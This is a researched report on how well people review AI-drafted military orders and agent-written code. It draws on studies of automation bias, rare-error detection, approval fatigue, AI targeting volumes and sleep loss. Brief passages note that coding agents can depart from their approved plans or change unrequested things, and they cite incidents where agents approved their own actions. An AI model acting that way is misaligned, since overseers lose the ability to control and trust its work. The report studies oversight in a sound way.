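The best military evidence comes from West Point, where Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers.

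In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where it was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

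This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, little better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but they also took the test three years apart. Everyone had a time limit, so the experiment can't show what effect the limit had.

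Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI already agreed. The number of trials is about what the design would produce with those included. A cadet who kept a correct answer in one of them would count as having rejected the advice.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. That is sensible if what they were told is true. Richard and colleagues point out that people can rely on a system to the right degree only if they know how well it performs, which is hard to know when an agent keeps changing.

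The civilians came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In harder rounds, which combined less time with less visible aircraft, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after advice from an AI and about 4 points more likely after advice from a human. So people under pressure may rely on whatever advice they have, and reviewers could be as lenient with a tired captain's draft as with an agent's. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, at an estimated 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

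### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss something when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Later studies found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

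In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain that when targets are rare, people mainly require more evidence before they say a target is there, and their eyesight does not get worse. They may also give up the search sooner.

An officer can reasonably require a stronger reason to check a claim when errors are rare. Suppose he doubts 80 percent of wrong claims and 10 percent of correct ones. If a fifth of an order's 600 claims are wrong, he will doubt 144 of them, and two-thirds of those doubts will be justified. If only 2 percent are wrong, he will doubt about 68, and only one in seven of those doubts will be justified. After a few dozen phone calls to the engineers that turn up no error, he will want a better reason before he makes another. He will then let some errors through even though he noticed something odd about them.

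Inattention adds to this. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

None of these experiments involved reading an order. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a medical image stays in front of the expert until she moves on, and so does a page of text, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a searcher knows what a target looks like, whereas a reviewer has to check a travel time to find out that it is wrong. It is also unclear whether the errors in an order should count as rare. Twelve errors in 600 claims is one per 50 claims, but it may also be one on every third page, and a reviewer may think in pages. The jump from 7 to 30 percent is therefore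 a poor forecast of how many errors an officer will miss.

The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and diseased blood cells in which it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that saying "nothing there" was correct. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to see the rare category where it did not exist. A staff officer seldom learns which errors he missed, which might protect him from the effect, but every order that causes no visible trouble is also a kind of feedback.

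Research on automation provides more direct evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

### When a better agent still does less harm

A more accurate agent can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch each remaining error. More errors will get through only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. That did not happen in Wolfe's experiments. In 1,000 images, people would miss 35 targets when 500 were present and three when ten were present.

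Suppose reviewers have time to trace every claim in an order with 12 errors and they catch 80 percent of them, so that 2.4 get through on average. If a better agent makes fewer errors, the reviewers can become less alert without letting more errors through, up to a point:

| Errors in the draft | Share the reviewers must catch to let no more than 2.4 through |
|---|---|
| 12 | 80% |
| 6 | 60% |
| 3 | 20% |
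| 2 | 0% |

Halving the number of errors the agent makes leaves more errors in the final order only if the reviewers' catch rate drops below 60 percent. If the agent makes only two errors, the order will have fewer errors than before even if nobody reviews it.

Headquarters that check thoroughly have the most to lose if their reviewers become careless with a new, more accurate agent. If six reviewers have time to trace only a fifth of the claims in work that contains 12 errors, about ten errors get through. With a new agent that makes six errors, at most six can get through, even if the reviewers check nothing.

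Harm may fall more slowly than the number of errors. If the agent stops misspelling place names but still gets bridge timings wrong, the average remaining error is more serious. If the average error becomes twice as harmful, halving the number of errors does not reduce total harm, even if the reviewers stay just as alert. A commander who drops the rehearsal because the agent has improved could also cause more harm than the improvement prevented.

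### What helps a reviewer, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to have people form their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) introduced this and similar methods of making people think before they rely on an AI. In the larger experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure accepted 44 percent of the AI's bad recommendations when they answered first and 59 percent when they saw the advice immediately.

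Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At that pace, a person could do about 65 puzzles an hour instead of 88, and would resist about 15 bad recommendations instead of 14. For a reviewer who can't get through the whole order anyway, the lower coverage nearly offsets the extra care.

If reviewers are already good, having them work out their own answers before seeing the agent's can reduce the number of errors they catch. In the example with six reviewers, spending a third more time on each claim would cut the number they can trace from 120 to 90. Those 90 claims contain 1.8 errors on average, so even reviewers who caught every error would catch fewer than the 1.9 they were already catching. Answering first therefore makes most sense for a few claims that have to be right. For example, an engineer could work out when the last vehicle will reach the bridge before she opens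 the agent's movement table, and she would get 0345.

Answering first also helps some people more than others. Participants who accepted a lot of bad advice early in the experiment tended to keep doing so. On hard puzzles, answering first seemed to raise their accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. It slowed the other participants down and left their accuracy about the same.

It fails when the person and the machine make the same mistake. In a study of ear infections that Rosbach and colleagues cite, almost no physician changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. If the engineer also forgets the length of the column, the agent's 0330 will only make her more certain.

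In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that long use of automation weakens the skills reviewers need, which would be another reason to do some work unaided. They recommend rotating reviewers, practising those skills and building deliberate pauses into agents' work, partly to counter approval fatigue, but they did not test these measures.

Holding people accountable has mixed results. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the group that got neither the money nor the feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct advice, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect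 of the money from that of the feedback. Military staff may also lack such immediate feedback, since they may wait days to learn that a travel time was wrong.

Punishment looks less promising. Haduong and Smith told some people that they would lose 80 cents for each wrong answer. These people became somewhat worse at sticking to a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it and gave either no explanation or a written one. Losing 80 cents is much less serious than being held responsible for a failed river crossing, but the result is a reason not to assume that higher stakes produce better checking.

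Reviewers also need to be able to admit when they could not verify something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when they were paid for accuracy. The AI in those experiments was almost always wrong, so the effect may be different with a more accurate one. A staff could make it easier for reviewers to admit this by putting "not verified" next to "approved" on the review form, which would take almost no time.

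Planted errors can train reviewers as well as test them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's group tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked. The group interrupted longer runs of searches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts reset people's expectations, so they then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

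This fits with Shaw and Nave's result. Half of their chatbot's answers were wrong, so people learned from feedback to be suspicious, whereas feedback on a nearly perfect machine leads people to relax. Exaggerated feedback can work too. In one study that Caruso and colleagues describe, people found more rare targets after researchers falsely told them they had missed some. A headquarters that tried this would have to deceive its own officers, and they would probably stop believing it.

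A burst of ten claims, five of them wrong, would take a reviewer half an hour at three minutes per claim, which is half the time each has in the example. The staff could run the burst the evening before, using an old order so that no planted error could reach a unit. But in the laboratory the bursts came between the searches they improved, so the effect may not last overnight. The extra false alarms would also take time. If they led the six reviewers to query four more correct claims in total, and each query meant a ten-minute phone call, the staff would lose another 40 minutes, enough to trace 13 claims.

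## Do reviewers look less closely when output grows?

Laboratory experiments can show how people review under a deadline for an hour or so, but not how they review when the work keeps growing for months. The best evidence on that comes from software development and military targeting. Developers now review large amounts of code that agents write, and their tools record every comment and approval. Targeting staffs have used AI to handle thousands of targets in a few weeks, but armed forces have published much less about how people check those targets.

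### A company that doubled its output

A software developer usually has a colleague review each change to a program before it goes into the product. The colleague can comment on the change, ask for corrections or approve it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of changes they each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records of 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

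The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent.

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept doing about the same amount of close review and simply approved much of the extra work. They may have read some of those changes carefully and found nothing wrong, but the records can't show this.

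The percentages don't show how much the totals changed. Out of every 100 changes at the start, humans commented on 39 and did not review 11. By the end, the company was making 310 changes for every 100 it had made at the start. Humans commented on about 65 of those 310 and did not review about 100. The company was closely reviewing more changes than before, but it was also letting through about nine times as many that nobody had looked at.

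Some of this was company policy. By the end, AI tools were reviewing 84 percent of changes, and the company had begun to approve some automatically. Reviewers having too much to do seems a more likely explanation for the rest than trust in AI, because AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than similar changes by the same developer in the same month.

The number of defects that reviewers missed is harder to measure. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues note that these measures miss unnoticed faults. They also estimate that each developer made 1.8 times as many changes and 1.4 times as many reversals, so there were more mistakes to undo even though a smaller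 share of changes was reversed.

### Rising approvals in open-source projects

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public data from open-source software projects to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes by coding agents over seven months in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The typical delay between a change arriving and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of that delay was probably waiting time, as in the queue model.

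Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had got used to approving the agents' changes. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But developers updated the agents during those months, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The data don't include a measure of code quality, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

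Other open-source data suggest the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five agents received more comments on average than human-written changes, although projects accepted them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review with AI-generated code.

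More comments don't necessarily mean closer inspection. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about a quarter of the comments that people wrote on agents' changes were instructions to an agent. Of the agents' changes that received any review, 58 percent were reviewed only by other agents.

### How developers describe their own reviews

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. About 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47 percent said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19 percent said less often. Developers also reported changes in pressure to review faster, with 42 percent reporting more and 13 percent less, and in code that was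 subtly wrong, with 40 percent reporting more and 26 percent less.

These are recollections, and only 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, so developers with complaints may be overrepresented. In at least one case described in the interviews, a team accepted an AI-written fix that solved one problem and only later noticed that it would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their email.

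One developer used to review code less closely when it came from colleagues whose code usually worked, but now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. A section chief who relies on knowing her captain's habits to decide how closely to check a draft would lose the same shortcut as the number of drafts grew.

Most survey respondents thought AI tools had made their own reviews better and faster, but people who used the tools found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews. In an earlier survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84 percent of frequent AI users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on code review.

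### Plans and tests as substitutes for checking

Developers who can't read everything their agents produce look for something shorter to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee their agents. The researchers did not watch them work. Twelve of the developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers.

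Several developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do. They worked hard to improve the plan, then paid little attention to the steps that followed. Reviewing the plan instead of the code saves time because the plan is much shorter, but an agent can depart from its plan.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That may be true, but a test covers only what its author thought of, and agents write many of the tests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in projects that accept some changes without review, 69 percent of agents' changes to tests were accepted without review, compared with 25 percent of their bug fixes. Developers on those projects probably saw the tests as low-risk, but a developer who relies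 on a passing test needs somebody to have checked it.

Some developers skimmed the agent's output for anything odd, and some simply trusted it in areas they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. This reliance on AI in unfamiliar areas resembles that of the Marine students who used it most outside their own fields.

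One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line individually, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. An officer who has to explain an order at a backbrief has a similar reason to read it closely.

Sending work back to an agent gives the reviewer more to check. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent to fix one thing, they had to review everything again because it might have changed something else. If a chief asks an agent to correct the 0330 arrival, she also needs to know whether it changed the time of anything else.

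### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Approval fatigue builds up through repetition, unlike automation bias, which can affect even the first decision a person makes with a machine.

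According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests to run commands. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. The company's test with dangerous commands is more informative. Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, according to the software site Hyrax, and the share they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

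Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands and still missed more than 870. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it used the results to justify letting software approve most actions.

A request can be hard to judge even for an alert reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A staff officer has the same difficulty if an agent asks her to approve "updated crossing timeline" without showing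 which times have changed.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may mean only that the user wanted something different. Even so, a headquarters would probably get better decisions by asking a chief to review one complete annex than by sending her 60 small changes. She would still have to check the arrival times, which are easy to miss in a long document.

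Repeated approval is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. This matters when people use past approvals to decide what an agent may do without asking. If a chief has approved 50 fuel tables in a row, a headquarters might conclude that the next one needs no review, even though she may have been too busy to check them closely.

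Automation may affect more than reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it also weakens their skills, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers also lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when something rare goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers' approvals could be used to train agents.

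Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas a person has to authorize an agent's actions as they happen. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it isn't evidence that people can't learn to oversee them. In the data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of agents' changes that projects accepted without review fell steadily, so some teams were adapting. The long-term decline that Mitchell and colleagues fear is plausible, but their position paper does not measure it.

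### Targets in Iran and Gaza

Targeting is closer to wartime staff work than software is, because a missed error can kill people and there is little time to correct it. Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, has the best official record of volume.

In a May 14 statement to a House subcommittee, the Pentagon's AI chief credited two systems, including the targeting platform Maven, with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had already given a total of more than 13,000 on April 8, the first day of a ceasefire according to Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026). The 38-day period comes from a commentary, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which cites Pentagon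 data for the number of strikes.

These totals count what US forces struck, not what AI proposed. On AI's part, Kane and Chaudhry cite press reporting that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

None of these sources reports how long anyone spent reviewing a target. 13,000 targets over 38 days averages about one every four minutes, around the clock. A single team reviewing them all would have had about four minutes for each, while 20 teams sharing the work would have had well over an hour. The number of teams is not public, so the total is consistent with either careful review or almost none.

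Reviewers may also have checked many targets before the war. The news site LatestLY reported that, according to Caine, more than 4,000 of the targets emerged during the fighting and were "immediately addressed". Reviewers probably had the least time for these. The others could have been on lists for months, though somebody would still have needed to check that the information was up to date.

Stanley writes that the systems cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and that coordinating targets across the Middle East now takes hours instead of weeks. He presents this as an achievement and doesn't say how much of the remaining time went to human checks. The number of users grew fourfold and the amount of data AI processed each day grew eightfold, so the amount per user doubled. This matches the increase in workload at the software company, but it measures data processed by AI rather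 than work reviewed by people.

A commentary in Responsible Statecraft cites a report by +972 Magazine that Israeli forces in Gaza cut the approval process to a few seconds. This figure is not official. If it is accurate, a reviewer would have had time to read a recommendation but not to trace it to its source.

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative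 Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the armed forces, which hold the records that could show how long reviewers took.

Human Rights Watch (2026), one of the witnesses' organizations, had already called in June for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. The moratorium would make review time less important in targeting, but it would not cover an agent that drafts a supply annex.

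### From code to orders

The software company's experience probably carries over to staff work in one respect. If staff officers also do the same amount of close review as output grows, and approve much of the rest without it, the commander will not be able to tell from the signature on an order whether they traced all of its claims or only a fifth.

Staffs, however, are less able than software developers to test their work or undo mistakes. A developer can run a program thousands of times before releasing it, and can often undo a faulty change within minutes. A division crosses a river once, and it can't rehearse against the actual enemy. Staffs can test some of an order in advance by adding up the fuel or driving the route, but they can't test whether the enemy will defend the far bank with one battalion. A software company can therefore safely let more changes through unreviewed than a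 headquarters can.

The developers' shortcuts would also be riskier in a headquarters. A commander who has approved a course of action may assume that the agent's annexes carry it out, much as developers assume that an agent follows its plan. Developers have some evidence that a program works when it passes its tests. The closest equivalent in staff work may be a complete set of annexes that agree with one another, but they could all contain the same wrong time, such as 0330.

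Deadlines also affect the two kinds of work differently. When reviewers fall behind, a change to a program can often wait until the next day, and the delays Yu and colleagues measured show that many did. An order has to go out while subordinate units still have time to use it, so a staff that falls behind has a stronger reason to approve what it hasn't read.

Software teams have a record of what reviewers did, and a headquarters could keep one too. A drafting system could log how long an officer had an annex open, which sources she looked at and what she changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change how they work to score well on the measure. For example, an officer who knows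 she is being timed can leave the annex open while she does something else.

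## What does lost sleep do to an officer's ability to find errors?

Staff officers often work through the night when a review can't wait until morning, and those who know the plan well enough to check it may have slept the least.

### How little staffs sleep

The newest figures cover all deployed troops, not just staffs. *At Sleep and Fatigue Management Summit, Military Experts Call Healthy Sleep* (Benedek, 2026) reports research showing that nearly 85 percent of deployed US service members get less than the recommended seven hours of sleep a night. A Pentagon health official, drawing on research with Ukrainian forces, told the summit that constant drone surveillance had effectively removed the safe rear areas where troops used to rest.

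Staffs seem to sleep less than the units they direct. *The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, describes an older study of two-week exercises at the Army's National Training Center in California. Squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while people at battalion and brigade level slept little more than four. That barely meets Army doctrine, which, according to the Army's medical research institute, WRAIR, requires four hours of sleep a day during operations.

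Toward the end of the exercises, the more senior people were "droning", a term from the Army's Ranger School for soldiers who respond when challenged but struggle to understand their situation or act on their own initiative. Such an officer can probably still answer questions about an order but is less likely to raise any without prompting.

Planners often notice sleep loss late. Five planners from the 3rd Infantry Division admit in *Lessons from Large Scale Combat Operations, Part III* (Kay, Cosmos and colleagues, 2023) that they ordered their section to rest only after everyone in the tent had been awake for more than 24 hours. This was during an exercise, without real enemy fire.

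### Slower work or missed errors

The experiment that most resembles a night in a headquarters is four decades old. Angus and Heslegrave (1985), in *Effects of sleep loss on sustained cognitive performance*, kept 12 students from the University of Toronto awake and working for 54 hours. Each sat alone with a computer terminal and a wall map, playing a duty officer in a battle between brigades. The students read messages, moved pins on the map, filed summaries and answered questions, some of them about travel times. They also took tests throughout, with these results:

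| Test | Score after one night without sleep | Score after two nights |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the right key for each brigade | 76% of rested level | 43% |
| Encoding and decoding map references | 72% | 41% |
| Logical reasoning | 57% | 26% |
| Detecting short tones among longer ones | 66% | 38% |

The students did the first three tests at their own pace. Their scores fell mainly because they gave fewer correct answers in the time available, and the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The tones came every two seconds, so the students could not slow down and missed more of them. Angus and Heslegrave suggest that tasks in which somebody else sets the pace may produce a different pattern of errors.

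This matters for a headquarters because tempo can prevent reviewers from slowing down. In the earlier example, six rested reviewers trace 120 claims in an hour and catch 1.9 of the order's 12 errors. If they have missed a night's sleep and slow down as much as the students did in the reasoning test, they trace about 68 claims and catch 1.1 errors. If the commander instead insists on all 120 claims, and their chance of noticing an error falls in proportion to the students' detection of tones, from 80 to 53 percent, they catch about 1.3.

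The two totals are close, but the commander learns much more from the reviewers who slowed down. They can tell him that 52 claims are still unchecked, so he can delay the order, find more reviewers or accept the risk. The reviewers who kept up give him 120 claims marked as checked, and nobody knows that the checking was poor.

The percentages come from a small group of students, and equipment failure lost some of the tone data for three of them. The message work most resembled a staff officer's job, but Angus and Heslegrave report only how long it took, not how accurate it was, because one mistake could lead to others before anyone corrected it. Their tests were also unusually demanding. Belenky and colleagues estimate a smaller loss, about 25 percent of useful mental work for each 24 hours awake. At that rate, the six reviewers would still trace 90 claims after one night without sleep.

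In *Effects of Fatigue on Simulation-Based Team Decision Making Performance* (Barnes, Coovert and colleagues, 2004), Air Force officers also performed worse the longer they stayed awake. Ten teams of three officers directed simulated aircraft in eight scenarios between early evening and the next morning, and team scores fell although practice should have raised them. The analysis was preliminary and describes no comparison group of teams that had slept.

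### What tired artillery teams stopped doing

Trained soldiers doing their own jobs can hold up better than students. In *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, Banderet, Stokes and colleagues describe a 1977 Army study of four five-man teams from the 82nd Airborne Division, whose job was to work out by hand how to aim artillery at targets the gunners could not see. Two teams worked for 38 hours, rested for 34 and worked for another 38. The other two expected to work for up to 86 hours but withdrew after 45 and 48.

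When an observer called for immediate fire, all four teams generally kept their figures accurate. But three of them became more than 35 percent slower at adjusting their fire, partly because they relied more on double-checking.

A similar slowdown could badly delay the review of changes to an order. If a rested reviewer can clear six changes an hour and receives four, each change takes an average of 30 minutes to clear, including time in the queue. If she takes 35 percent longer on each change, she can clear only about 4.4 an hour, and the average rises to two and a quarter hours. Even if she is as careful as when rested, she may approve a correction after the battalion has left.

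The teams neglected work that nobody needed immediately. They were supposed to prepare the figures for planned targets in advance, tell the gun crews which targets had priority, and later update the figures with new corrections. In *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat*, Banderet, Stokes and colleagues counted the tasks each team never completed. In the first 36 hours, no team left out more than 9 percent of the initial preparation, but the teams left out 12, 36, 86 and 100 percent of the updates.

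Two teams often had to rush their calculations when an observer called for fire on a planned target, and they left out corrections to save time. Both also made errors that would have endangered friendly troops. Late in the simulation, one team typically took more than five minutes to deliver fire that artillery doctrine requires in under 20 seconds.

Updating was the only part of this work that one man did alone. Nobody asked him for the results or told him whether they were right, and skipping it caused only small inaccuracies, so the study can't show which of these conditions led the teams to neglect updating. An officer who checks an annex alone at night works under similar conditions, though an error in her annex may do much more harm. Nobody asks which claims she traced, and she rarely learns which errors she missed.

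Belenky and colleagues report that early in the same study, if the researchers called for fire on a hospital, a team would check its map and question the request. After about 24 hours, the teams stopped updating their maps and fired without hesitation, whatever the target. They could still do the calculations but no longer knew what they were firing at.

Banderet and colleagues don't mention the hospital in either of their reports, so this story is weaker evidence than their counts of unfinished tasks. Belenky and colleagues also write that the teams' accuracy never suffered, but the original reports show that it declined for planned targets in two teams. Still, the story is consistent with the neglected updates. An equally sleep-deprived reviewer might confirm the battalion's travel time without asking when its last vehicle will reach the river.

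Belenky found a similar loss of orientation when he interviewed soldiers after the 1991 Gulf War. American crews who had slept only in snatches for more than 48 hours destroyed two of their own platoon's armored vehicles. They aimed accurately but thought they were firing forward when they were firing along their own line. A single incident can't show that lost sleep was the cause, especially because the battle was fought at night and at close range.

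### Problems that nobody thinks of

Lost sleep also seems to make people worse at thinking of problems that nobody has mentioned, which is how a reviewer finds an omission. In *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) tested 62 Norwegian naval cadets before simulated combat missions, once when rested and once after five days with about two and a half hours' sleep a day. The cadets had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem they could foresee.

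Rested cadets listed an average of 4.7 tactical problems, such as how to reach the target area undetected, and tired cadets listed 3.5. The average number of moral problems they listed, such as the risk of killing civilians, fell from 3.0 to 2.0. The judges who rated the answers did not know which cadets were tired.

The problems that tired cadets did list were not significantly less important on average. Olsen and colleagues think that training may have made spotting the obvious ones almost automatic. If so, a tired reviewer will probably still notice that an agent has left out the usual paragraph on civilian casualties, but may not think of a problem peculiar to this river. The lists don't show how well the cadets then performed, and four hours' sleep is better than two and a half. But the study is valuable because it tested people who had slept too little for several days, as staffs do,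 while many experiments keep people awake all night.

Tired people also learn less from being wrong. In *Feedback Blunting* (2015), 13 people who had gone 62 hours without sleep and 13 rested people learned by trial and error when to respond to a signal and when to hold back. The researchers then reversed the rules without warning. The sleep-deprived group had great difficulty adapting, and their skin reacted less to the results of their choices. Their performance on a test of working memory was not significantly worse, so a tired officer may seem able to follow a briefing and still fail to change his mind when he is wrong.

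An officer who reviews an agent's work needs to adapt in this way. Suppose she has learned that the agent's fuel tables are reliable and its movement tables are not, and then an update reverses this. Two or three wrong fuel figures should make her check the rest of the table if she is rested, but if she is tired, she may correct each one and keep trusting the others. However, nobody in the experiment reviewed a document, and few officers stay awake for 62 hours.

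### Can tired people tell that they are getting worse?

When a person makes a mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, the brain produces an electrical signal within a fraction of a second. *Errors and Action Monitoring* describes an experiment in which one sleepless night weakened this signal, even on easy trials where people made no more mistakes than usual. Lost sleep can therefore weaken the brain's response to errors before it worsens performance.

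*Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (Chmiel and Nadobnik, 2026) reviewed 82 studies of brain signals and found that sleep loss often changed the signals even when people's behavior was only slightly worse. Later stages of processing, including those in which people evaluate what they have seen, suffered more than early perception. Most of the studies had small samples of healthy young adults. They also provide little evidence about how people find mistakes in somebody else's document, because accepting a wrong arrival time during a review is a different kind of error from pressing the wrong key in an experiment.

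The largest recent test offers only weak support for the common claim that tired workers don't realize how tired they are. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) compared 91 people kept awake for a night with 91 who slept normally. Participants rated their own performance after each of several short tests. The sleepless people had an estimated 55 percent chance of correctly placing their performance above or below the middle of the group, compared with 59 percent for the rested people.

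That is a small difference, and guessing would give about 50 percent. Even rested people judged their own performance poorly, so a commander should not rely on a reviewer who says she is fine, whether or not she has slept. Earlier studies disagree about the effect. One that Sundelin and colleagues cite found reduced awareness of errors in people who had slept too little for three nights, but not in people who had missed a whole night. If that is right, a staff sleeping four hours a night has more reason to worry than the large study suggests.

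How tired an officer reports feeling also depends on when she is asked. After about the first 18 hours, the students in Angus and Heslegrave's study reported feeling more tired in the middle of a work session than just after a short break. An officer who decides during a break that she can review another annex may therefore change her mind partway through it.

### Can faster drafting buy sleep?

Agents might solve part of this problem, because people can sleep while an agent drafts. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of an artillery unit in which crews who slept four hours a night had three more hours to work each day than crews who slept seven. For two or three days, the crews who slept less put more rounds on target. After that they put fewer on target, even with the extra hours. If agents saved each staff officer three hours a day, an officer who sleeps four hours a night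 could sleep seven.

But commanders have other uses for the time officers could spend sleeping. The brigade at Fort Polk used some of its saved time for wargaming, which is also a good use. If a commander instead asks for two more courses of action, the same tired officers will have more to review.

None of these sleep studies compared staffs that draft with agents and staffs that draft by hand, so they can't show whether faster drafting leads to more sleep. The participants also didn't review AI-drafted orders. A staff college could study both questions. In the test with planted errors, some reviewers could check the order after a full night's sleep and others after several nights of four hours' sleep. In a longer exercise, the organizers could record how much the staff slept with and without agents.

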